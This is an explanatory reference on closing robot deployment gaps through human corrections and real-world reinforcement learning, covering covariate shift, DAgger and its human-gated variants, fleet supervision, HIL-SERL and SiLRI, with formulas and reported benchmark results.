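# Real-world reinforcement learning and fleet data for closing robot deployment gaps

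## Why robots fail after deployment and how learning on the job is meant to help

Engineers usually train a robot's control program on recordings of people steering a robot through a task, then install the program and leave it unchanged. Programs made this way often do well in the laboratory but much worse in a shop, a factory or an unfamiliar kitchen, a drop in performance known as the deployment gap. Learning on the job is meant to close this gap by using data from the robot's workplace to update the program. The methods differ mainly in what they learn from, which may be a person's corrections, the robot's own attempts, or the pooled attempts of many robots.

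### Policies, and learning by copying

A robot's control program, called a policy, repeatedly takes in camera images, joint readings and usually a written instruction, and outputs movements until the task ends. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pre-trained policy. Its developers typically start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings from many robots, so that it can connect the word "mug" with the object in the picture before anyone demonstrates a particular mug. VLAs still struggle in new surroundings or on a new type of robot, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues note in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026). Users therefore fine-tune them, which means training them further on a small set of recordings from the new setting.

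Those recordings are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the whole task while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's actions. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy those actions. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π with parameters θ, which receives an observation o_t at time t and produces an action a_t. Training adjusts θ to maximise the average of log π_θ(a_t | o_t) over the recordings, which makes the person's actions as probable as possible given what the robot saw at each moment. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded.

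Suppose the task is to pick up a phone charger and push it into a wall socket, and a person has demonstrated it fifty times. In every recording, the plug reaches the socket roughly straight. Like any model, the trained policy makes small errors, and one day it closes the gripper a few millimetres off centre, leaving the plug at an angle. No demonstration includes a tilted plug, so the policy's next action is partly a guess. It pushes, the plug skids across the faceplate, and the cameras now show a scene even less like the recordings.

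The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for cases where a policy's own errors lead the robot into situations that differ from those in its training data. It is one form of distribution shift, which covers any such difference, whatever the cause. A policy trained on recorded demonstrations can therefore have a low error on the recordings and still fail on the robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that all versions of the method share this limitation. Chatbots suffer less, according to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a paper on one of its vision-language-action models (VLAs), because a model with a static output does not have to act in a physical scene that its last mistake has altered. The company's rule of thumb is that demonstrations alone easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but very rarely every time.

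### Where the gap comes from

The world can also differ from the recordings before the robot moves, simply because the room has changed. *SEVO* (Fang, Zhuang and Miao, 2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small pre-trained VLA, to pick up a transparent water bottle and set it aside, using 120 demonstrations from one room with a dark floor. The policy succeeded in 70% of trials in that room, 35% in unseen rooms with similarly dark floors, and 0% in a laboratory with a bright white floor, with 100 trials for each figure. Adding more varied recordings, a red lamp and a computer-drawn highlight over the bottle raised success to 75% in the unseen rooms but only to 5% in the laboratory. A new policy trained with the same additions on 80 demonstrations from the laboratory itself could grasp the bottle there.

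A much larger field test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. In September and October 2026, the team ran robots at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. Operators made up tasks using objects at each site, and the systems attempted them without any local training. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. Separately, the team recorded 100 demonstrations per task at the test site, on the same robot, and fine-tuned several VLAs on them. The best of these, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, then averaged 84% success on a Franka arm, a common research robot, and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. Because the two parts of the study used different tasks, the gap between 13% and 84% could overstate or understate the benefit of local data by an unknown amount. Local data was also not enough for every model. G0.5,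 another VLA trained on the same demonstrations, reached only 16% on the Franka, and no policy completed any task on a humanoid robot.

New objects also lower success rates, and the size of the pre-trained model seems to affect by how much. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the VLA π0 averaged 72% on four household tasks and lost about 14 points when the objects were unfamiliar and in new positions. ACT, a smaller policy without a language model, fell from 48% to 5%. Pre-training helped much less in the water-bottle study, where ACT and SmolVLA scored within five points of each other in unseen rooms.

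*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested one of Google DeepMind's robot policies inside a video-generating model and ranked changes to the scene by how much they hurt performance. Adding extra objects hurt least, changing the background hurt more, and giving the robot a new object to handle hurt most. The simulated success rates tracked the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.86. In one generated clip, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object. The ranking covers only one policy, and SmolVLA's collapse on a white floor shows that a change of background alone can make a policy fail.

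Recent real-robot evidence suggests that dim lighting harms robot policies less than its reputation implies. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, tested four policies on a cheap arm in normal room light and in light about eleven times dimmer. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light, probably because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which left the front camera's images only 3% darker. The sample is too small to rule out a ten-point drop in success rate, and the policies were never tested on the dark images that a camera with fixed exposure would have produced. Lighting affects a policy only through changes in its input, which room brightness alone predicts poorly.

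Hardware is a less obvious source of failure. A policy sends commands to the arm's low-level controller, and the arm usually moves a little less than commanded. The shortfall varies even between units of the same model because of manufacturing differences, wear and details such as cable tension. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of moving a box from the floor to a desk. The policy succeeded 98% of the time on the Franka arm used for the demonstrations and 18% of the time on another Franka of the same model. When they replayed one recorded movement, the first arm strayed 6.3 mm from the original path and the second 32.6 mm. A comparison of two arms is too small to determine how much of that difference comes from wear. Wear can also create a gap between training and deployment on a robot that never leaves its bench.

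Teams can fix some of these problems with ordinary engineering instead of waiting for the robot to learn on the job. Lee and colleagues had the policy predict movements instead of commands, and added a calibration step, usually under a minute of random motion, that translates movements into commands for a given arm. Success on the second Franka rose to 84%. Huang and colleagues similarly use calibration to correct for differing motor offsets among the low-cost arms on their test bench.

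Long tasks give a robot more chances to fail, even when conditions stay the same. If a task has twenty stages, each stage succeeds 98% of the time and nothing repairs a failed stage, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time. Robots can also fail in the transitions between stages. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to restock bags of crisps. They observed that when training recordings stop at the end of each stage, the policy learns to stand still there.

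More demonstrations before deployment would narrow all of these gaps. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that they would not close them, because everyday places vary without limit and keep changing, so a deployed robot will eventually meet something that causes an error, however broad its training was. This is why researchers are interested in robots that learn from their errors.

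### Learning from outcomes

Copying alone cannot teach a robot to correct its mistakes because, as Physical Intelligence explains, a policy that trains on its own past actions as if they were demonstrations learns to repeat them, errors included. Training also needs a signal that marks what went wrong. One option is an intervention, in which a person takes control in the middle of the task. The actions recorded from then on, called corrections, show how to recover from problems the policy actually ran into. The other option is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the policy on the outcomes of its own attempts.

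In the charger task, an episode is one attempt, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. A person or a mechanism must then put the charger back on the table, which is called the reset. A reward scores the attempt. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 at the moment an episode ends in success and 0 at every other moment.

A 0 at the end of a failed episode doesn't show which movement caused the failure, and the robot may have made hundreds of small ones. A value function, which is a learned estimate of how well the episode will turn out from a given moment, helps find the mistake. The estimate might be 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of success, when the gripper holds a plug straight, but 0.4 when the plug is tilted. If the estimate falls at the grasp, then the grasp was the mistake, even though the failure only became visible at the socket.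 Physical Intelligence compares this to judging a chess position by the probability of winning from it.

A critic estimates the same thing for a particular action. From the tilted plug, pushing harder might be worth 0.2, while backing off and gripping again might be worth 0.7. A policy that pushes six times in ten and regrips the other four averages 0.4, which is the value of that moment. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two estimates:

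A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, Q is the critic and V is the value function. Pushing has an advantage of −0.2 and regripping has an advantage of +0.3, so training makes regripping more common.

Rewards can also price time. Sala Sisó and colleagues charge the robot one point for every time step and 80 points for a failure, so that on a successful attempt the value function amounts to a forecast of the time remaining. They do without a separate critic and compare forecasts made 25 steps apart. If the charger robot had 40 steps to go and now has 15, it is exactly on schedule and the advantage is zero. If it fumbled and still has 40 to go, it has lost 25 steps and the advantage is negative. If it has only 5 to go, it has gained 10. (The published version divides everything by the average length of the task, so that long and short tasks are comparable.)

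All of this experience goes into a replay buffer, from which training draws its samples. A critic can score an action regardless of who or what took it, so the buffer can hold demonstrations, corrections, clean successes and failed attempts. Wang and colleagues keep an offline buffer of older recordings and an online buffer that fills while the robots work.

### The loop, in batches or without stopping

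Every method for learning on the job follows some version of the same loop. The robot runs the current policy while the system records each attempt and its outcome. A training process updates the policy on those records, and the robot then runs the new version. The training data now includes tilted plugs because the policy itself keeps producing them.

Sala Sisó and colleagues alternate between collecting data and training. The robot works, and an operator steps in only when it goes wrong. They then add the new episodes to the old demonstrations, train the value function, label every action as good or bad by its advantage, and train the policy on the labelled data. Each round starts again from the original pre-trained model so that errors do not carry over from one round to the next. Performance started to slip once the robot's own attempts dominated the data, so more rounds are not always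 better.

Wang and colleagues update the policy while the robots work. A fleet, meaning several robots that run the same policy and send their data to one training process, keeps adding to the online buffer. The training process draws on both buffers and periodically sends out a new policy. Wang and colleagues argue that the batch approach adapts slowly when conditions shift because it cannot use an experience until the next round of training. Training in batches lengthens the retraining delay, which is the time between a failure and the moment a corrected policy is running on the robots. But it also leaves a pause in which to test the new policy before anyone relies on it, whereas with continuous updating the robots may run a policy that nobody has tested.

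Wang and colleagues expect fresh experience to correct distribution shifts quickly. Building on that expectation, an optimist about AI safety could argue more broadly that robots will keep meeting unfamiliar conditions, but their first failures there will be small and visible, and the training loop will correct them before they become dangerous. The last part of this reference tests that argument.

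## Collecting human corrections and training on them

A person who watches the charger robot tilt its plug knows what it should do next. Turning that knowledge into training data is hard because people's corrections can be late, hesitant or inconsistent. Most methods for learning from corrections build on an algorithm called DAgger.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, which is short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

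1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy trains on the demonstrations.
2. That policy runs by itself while the system records every situation it reaches.
3. For each of those situations, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The system adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the team keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

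In the charger task, the expert would label the moments when the plug is tilted "back off and grip again". The label goes into the data without moving the robot. The expert can also control the robot for some of the steps in early rounds, when the policy is still so bad that it gets into situations a better one would never see.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game. A policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert's labels for those moments taught later versions how to get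 free.

### What one mistake can cost

Ross and colleagues also give limits on how badly each method can do. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 0 for a perfect step. J(π) is the expected total cost of running policy π for the whole episode, and π* is the expert. For plain copying,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. For DAgger, after enough rounds,

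J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant that does not grow with T

Here ε is the same kind of error rate, but measured over the situations that the learner's own policies visit. The symbol u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the expected cost of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The copying bound contains T² because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to errors on up to T steps. With DAgger there are still T chances, but each mistake adds at most u to the expected cost.

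With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the copying bound allows extra errors equivalent to 100² × 0.001 = 10 completely failed steps. If an expert could undo any mistake in one step, u would be 1 and DAgger's bound (leaving out the constant) would be 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If recovery took five steps, the bound would be 0.5.

If the robot drops a glass it is carrying, the expert can do nothing useful after taking over, so nearly every remaining step is a failure and u approaches 100. DAgger's bound becomes 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for copying. Ross and colleagues note that u can grow as large as T in the worst case. Their racing game was a favourable setting because it put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall.

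Both formulas are upper bounds, and real policies may do better. In this example, a copying policy that never recovers from its first mistake would lose about 5 steps on average, because that mistake can come at any point in the episode. The two values of ε can also differ. A clumsy policy gets into more varied situations than an expert does, so the same model may make more errors in them, which would shrink DAgger's advantage.

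### Letting the person take control

DAgger assumes that an expert can name the right action without being in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people are bad at this. People steer by watching how the machine responds, which they can't do if it ignores their input. If control switches back and forth between person and policy, the machine seems to lag and people start to overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

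In human-gated DAgger, the policy runs until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, guides the robot back to safety and hands back control. Only the actions recorded while the person is in control enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The first policy trained on 10,000 human actions, and each of five further rounds added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than plain DAgger or copying, measured by collisions and by how often the car left the road. Plain DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was driving more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels had got worse. They also warn that their method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react in time. A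 dropped glass can fall too quickly for a person to step in, so human gating does not solve the problem of irreversible mistakes.

*RoboPrompt* (2026) lets a person occasionally guide the policy while it keeps running, without steering the whole arm. It reports DAgger rounds with π0.5 on three real tasks, including putting bread in a toaster. Each round raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next round.

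### Which frames to keep, and how much they count

Human-gated DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own, including both good behaviour worth reinforcing and the mistakes that made the person step in. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) presents Sirius, a system that separates the two. It sorts every recorded moment into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's own actions, and the robot's actions just before a takeover. The last class covers 15 actions, or about two seconds, which is how long their operator took to react to a mistake.

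Sirius trains by imitation, but each recorded action counts in proportion to a weight:

w = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is the share of the data that belongs to class c, and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. The designers set corrections to 50%, the moments before a takeover to 0%, and demonstrations to their actual share. Other robot actions make up the rest. Suppose the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% pre-takeover moments and 65% other robot actions. Each correction then gets a weight of 5, each demonstration 1, each of the other robot actions about 0.46, and each pre-takeover moment 0.

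Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. While the policy was still learning, the person and robot together completed every task, and the share of time the person spent steering fell from round to round. Tests on the simulated tasks supported giving corrections a 50% share in training, since a lower share made too little use of them and a higher one left too little variety in the data.

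Liu and colleagues also tested which data to delete when storage fills up. They capped the replay buffer at 500 episodes, which was 15% of the data for one simulated task and 30% for the other. When they first deleted the episodes with the fewest interventions, the policy did as well as or better than it did with all the data, and it reached 90% success in half as many passes over the data. Deleting the oldest episodes first did not work as well. Much of the data's value seems to be in the corrections, even those collected with an early, bad policy.

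The two-second rule came from one operator, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. Someone slower would leave bad actions in the data, and someone jumpier would cause the system to throw away good ones. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, replace the fixed window with a model of when people step in:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − c)

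Q_person is the value of the action the person would take, Q_robot is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the standard normal curve that converts the result into a probability. If the person does nothing, this counts as evidence that the robot's behaviour was good enough. On four simulated tasks, MILE did as well as or better than Sirius and human-gated DAgger with the same number of interventions. But the simulated people used the same formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage it would not have with real operators.

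Inconsistency between operators is harder to fix by weighting the data. If one person backs the plug out to the left and another to the right, both are correct, but a policy that blends the two motions may do neither. Reinforcement learning, which the next section covers, can use imperfect interventions because it also learns from the outcome of each attempt.

The first moments of a takeover cause a different problem, because people often pause to work out what is happening or jerk the arm as their controller catches up with the arm's position. A policy that copies these moments learns to hesitate in the situations where it most needs to act. Many policies also output several actions at a time, called a chunk, and a chunk that spans the takeover contains both the robot's mistake and the person's response. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) deals with both problems by training only on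 chunks in which a person supplied every action.

*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) instead tries to smooth the handover from robot to operator. The operator can first rewind the robot to any point in the last five seconds. A display then shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the two can be lined up, and the hand command shifts gradually from the robot's to the operator's over two seconds. For those two seconds, the training data contain the operator's own commands, because the blended command still includes part of the robot's last one.

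### How early to step in, and who decides

If the person takes over too late, after the plug has skidded onto the floor, the correction shows how to pick it up off the floor but not how to avoid the tilt. Taking over early is safer but wastes the person's time on movements the robot could already do. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats timing as a question of data quality and examines which starting point produces the better policy for the same number of human actions.

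In this method, the robot decides when to call for help. The system records the signals passed from the VLA's image and language component to its action component, and finds the main patterns in those signals across the original demonstrations. During a task, it measures how much of the current signal these patterns leave unexplained, and calls a person if the amount crosses a threshold.

The person's first few actions then adjust the threshold. If the person immediately reverses the robot's last movement, the call for help probably came too late, so the threshold falls. If the policy would have done much the same as the person, the call probably came too early, so the threshold rises. Across 11 simulated tasks, this produced better policies than the alternatives in most settings, given equal amounts of human help. The method has to learn from some late calls, which do little harm when a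 plug is tilted but could mean a broken glass.

Earlier methods used other signals to decide when to call a person. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and calls a person when they disagree. ThriftyDAgger (2021) combines novelty with the estimated risk that the task will fail. In ARMADA (2025), robots also detect their own failures. Over three rounds of testing, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points for ARMADA and 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA's share had more room to fall because its robots rewind before a person takes over, so they needed more help than Sirius's in the first round.

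Liu and colleagues left the decision with the person because they wanted every task to succeed, and if an alarm missed a failure, nobody would be there to catch it. But this means somebody has to watch each robot the whole time, which becomes impractical with a large fleet.

### Few people, many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a small number of people among many robots. The system gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. Someone who starts helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are idle.

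They judge each way of allocating people by its return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Their best rule puts robots that are stuck and need a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is unsure what to do, then robots that look likely to get stuck. At the start of training the rule ignores stuck robots. A bad policy will soon get stuck again, so people's time is better spent steering the robots that can still move and collecting data from them.

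With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives, but the supervisors were well-trained programs rather than people. With four real arms pushing a block and two human supervisors, the rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues attribute this partly to people choosing arbitrarily between equally good actions. A policy trained on those choices looks unsure even when it needs no help, so supervisors are sent to robots that don't need them. The model also assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled and can switch robots instantly with a perfect understanding of the situation. Real supervisors would probably be slower and take over late more often.

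### Backing up before trying again

Even a well-timed correction can teach the policy less than it could, because operators usually continue from wherever the robot is when they step in, and the policy then has to learn a new skill from an unfamiliar position. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives operators two rules. First, they must move the robot back to a position that is familiar from the demonstrations before completing the current stage of the task. Second, the episode ends as soon as the intervention does.

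The first rule teaches the policy to retry. Backing away from a socket takes much less precision than inserting a plug, so a policy can learn it from less data. If each attempt at a stage succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back out, four independent attempts all fail about 2.6% of the time. The second rule, stopping early, keeps later stages free of situations that the policy reached only with a person's help. In a simulated assembly task, it improved results even without the first rule.

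Under ordinary human-gated collection, the ratio of recovery to correction started at about 1:3 and fell to 1:10 in later rounds, while under RaC's rules it stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a sample from DROID, a large public set of robot recordings, under 4% of episodes included a recovery.

After training on five hours of data, RaC's policy hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. The earlier ALOHA Unleashed reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The success rates are too close to tell apart with 60 trials, so the main result is that RaC used less data. Some of that difference may have come from the equipment, since the robots and models differed. Hu and colleagues' comparison on their own robot is more reliable. In that comparison, RaC needed at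 most half as much data as full demonstrations and also beat human-gated DAgger.

RaC's policies take longer to finish because they keep retrying. RaC also ends each episode after a human intervention, which makes it awkward to use in a working shop or factory, where someone would have to finish the job and reset the scene each time. Sirius fits that setting better because its operators hand control back to the robot, which continues the task.

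### Reusing a correction somewhere else

These methods all teach the robot what to do in situations like the ones where people corrected it, and it may need many more corrections before the lesson carries over to a new kitchen. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) aims to achieve that transfer with a handful of corrections. The person takes over as usual and also describes the problem in a sentence, for example that the mug should stay clear of the coffee machine. A vision-language model turns this into a small program with two main parts: a gate, which determines when the rule applies, and a cost, which rises as the robot does what the person objected to.

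The system then checks the program against the recording. The cost has to be higher just before the takeover than while the person was steering, and it has to reach its trigger level before the person stepped in. If either check fails, the model revises the program. When the robot later meets a similar situation, the VLA proposes several possible movements, the system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost. The VLA never changes, so a new rule takes effect without retraining.

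In simulation, fine-tuning π0.5 on five to eight corrections per task helped when the robot started from the positions in which people had corrected it, but not with new object positions or in unseen scenes. The rules worked in all three cases. On a coffee mug task, using the rules led to 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on at least as many. On three real tasks, robots using the rules completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. However, with new object positions in a familiar scene, their lead over the unmodified π0.5 was not statistically significant.

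DAgger-style methods often need tens or hundreds of corrections, so a comparison using so few is weak evidence of which approach would work better with plenty of data. The rules also have limits that more corrections would not remove. They cannot specify how hard to press, they depend on accurate object tracking, and they can only choose among the available movements, so a rule cannot save the mug if none of those movements would.

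## Reinforcement learning on a robot with a person ready to take over

Reinforcement learning evaluates corrections by their outcomes instead of copying them, so a policy can end up better than the person who corrected it. But a robot that starts with random movements may never push a plug into a socket, and if only success earns a reward, it has nothing to learn from. Demonstrations and interventions provide the early successes.

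### The HIL-SERL procedure

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, the system that most later work in this area uses for comparison. *Science Robotics* published it in 2025. Its predecessor, SERL, learned from demonstrations but not corrections, and handled shorter and simpler tasks. HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task:

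1. The team mounts cameras on the robot's wrist, adds fixed ones if the wrist view misses something, and crops the images to the area that matters.
2. A person steers the robot through the task and presses a button whenever it has succeeded. This takes about five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of everything else. An image classifier trains on them and then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
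3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
4. The robot starts to practise. Its policy chooses a movement ten times a second, and a practice buffer stores every step. Meanwhile, a training process draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the critic and the policy, and periodically sends the new policy to the robot.
5. The person watches, and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for a position it could not recover from. Corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer.
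6. The person steps in often at first and less as the policy improves. Training ends when the robot succeeds reliably on its own.

The underlying algorithm is off-policy, meaning that its critic can train on anyone's actions. For each recorded step, it moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is what the current policy would do there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The estimate rises first for the movement just before a success, then for the one before that, and so on back to the start of the episode. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly, with a small bonus for varied behaviour so that it keeps exploring.

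Human actions make up at least half of every batch, but they affect the policy only through the critic.

Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task. Doing so leads the critic to overestimate how well the robot will do, probably because the training data then contains bad positions followed by success, and it can make training unstable. Their own operators started with long interventions but needed only short ones once the policy had improved.

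### The controller and the gripper

Exploration involves some random movement, which is risky when the robot is pressing a memory card into a motherboard. The policy therefore sends target positions to an impedance controller instead of driving the motors directly. The controller runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the arm towards the target like a damped spring. The pull grows with distance, so a target deep inside the motherboard would produce a damaging force. A softer spring would be safer but less accurate, so HIL-SERL keeps the spring stiff and caps the distance between the arm and the target. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 5 millimetres, for example, the spring's force could never exceed 10 newtons.

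The policy also receives the arm's position relative to where the gripper started that episode, and in most tasks the start varies at random by a few centimetres. A shifted start looks the same to the policy as a shifted target, so the trained robot could still insert a memory card while someone moved the motherboard.

Arm movements are continuous, but a gripper can only open, close or stay as it is. Luo and colleagues found that a continuous policy approximates such choices badly, so they train a second critic for the gripper alone. It scores the three options (or the nine combinations, if there are two grippers), and the robot executes the highest-scoring one along with the policy's arm movement. A small penalty for each gripper action discourages needless opening and closing.

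### Results against imitation

Luo and colleagues trained twelve policies for one or two arms. The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys, flipping an object in a pan and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt policy took 6 hours.

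For ten of the tasks, the baseline was human-gated DAgger, trained with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. For the whip and pan tasks, where a person can hardly intervene mid-movement, the baseline was plain imitation learning from 50 and 200 demonstrations. The imitation policies averaged 49.7% success and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

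| Task | Training time | Imitation success | Imitation speed | HIL-SERL speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
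| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would matter on a production line. In another team's test, reported in *UniIntervene* (2026), HIL-SERL had a lower average success rate, 81% across five tasks, with a person in control for 34.3% of the training time.

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% on the pan task, 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Corrections therefore seem to matter most in precise work, where the robot has to react to what it sees and feels, and least in a single rehearsed motion.

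The team also tracked the gripper's path as the robot learned to insert the memory card. As training progressed, the paths formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot. Inside the funnel, a slight change to the robot's action sharply lowered the critic's estimates, which suggests that the policy had learned which movements mattered. The imitation policy's paths stayed more spread out.

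### Why the robot becomes faster than its teacher

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning favors quick successes over slow ones, because the discount γ in the critic's formula makes a success n steps away worth γⁿ now. Luo and colleagues used γ = 0.97 for the memory card, with 10 steps per second. At the start of an attempt, a success after the imitation policy's 8.3 seconds would be worth about 0.08, compared with 0.23 for HIL-SERL's 4.8 seconds.

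The same discounting can favor a fast, risky attempt over a slower, reliable one. Suppose a three-second attempt works 60% of the time and otherwise fails permanently. Its value is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, more than that of a certain success after five seconds. A reward of 0 for every failure also treats running out of time the same as breaking the part. Haste was not a problem in Luo and colleagues' tests, where the robot could often retry within an episode, but it could matter for fragile objects. A discount closer to 1 reduces the pressure to rush. At 0.985, the value they used for the pan, a success after three seconds is worth only about 1.35 times as much as one after five.

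### When the person's corrections are poor

HIL-SERL uses all human data in the same way, regardless of quality. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, examined 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their attempts to get it onto the hook varied widely. Copying people helps where they act consistently but may do harm where they vary.

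Their system, SiLRI, trains a model of the person on the demonstrations and corrections. For any situation, the model gives the person's average action and a spread σ, which is large where people act inconsistently. The policy then maximises the critic's score subject to a limit:

(distance from the person's average action)² ≤ 6σ + 0.1

The 6 is the number of directions in which the arm can move and turn, and the value for each ranges from −1 to 1. A σ of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.22, which keeps the policy close to what the person does, while a σ of 0.2 gives a limit of 1.3, which leaves the policy plenty of room to try something else.

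To enforce the limit, SiLRI learns a multiplier λ for each situation. This multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and drifts back towards zero once the policy is within it. In the policy's training, imitation has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) and the critic has the rest. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1, giving imitation more than half the weight, and later settled at around 0.3, reducing imitation's share to about 23%.

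Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of arm. Objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. The ICML 2026 version of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports the same result for nine tasks.

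In final tests of 15 trials per task, SiLRI hung the knot every time, human-gated DAgger 53% of the time and HIL-SERL never. The three methods pushed a T-shaped block into place 67%, 53% and 27% of the time, respectively. Imitation thus beat HIL-SERL on both tasks, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. Zhao, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the larger workspace, which gives reinforcement learning more to explore. They also found that HIL-SERL depends on tight limits on where the arm can go, because its critic is accurate only where the robot has been.

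The imitation policies were brittle, however. Human-gated DAgger closed a bin lid in 93% of undisturbed trials but only 7% of those in which someone moved the bin as the gripper approached. SiLRI fell only from 100% to 93%. It also coped better with an unskilled operator. On the T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps to finish and an unskilled one 125. With one training run per operator, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74%, while human-gated DAgger's averaged 63% and varied much more. Two runs are too few to measure the effect of skill precisely.

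The team's rules for operators differ from the usual advice for imitation learning, which is to step in early. The person demonstrates the whole task in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the person lets it run until time is up, so that the critic can learn where that leads. If the same error happens twice in the same place, the person steps in earlier in the next episode. After five failures in a row, the person demonstrates the whole task again. These rules make sense only where a failed attempt does no damage, which a later section on preventing harm discusses.

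The reward classifier also needs correcting. Even one with 95% precision on recorded images makes many mistakes when the robot practises, because the robot reaches positions that the images did not cover. In SiLRI, the operator marks these mistakes with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains on them during the session.

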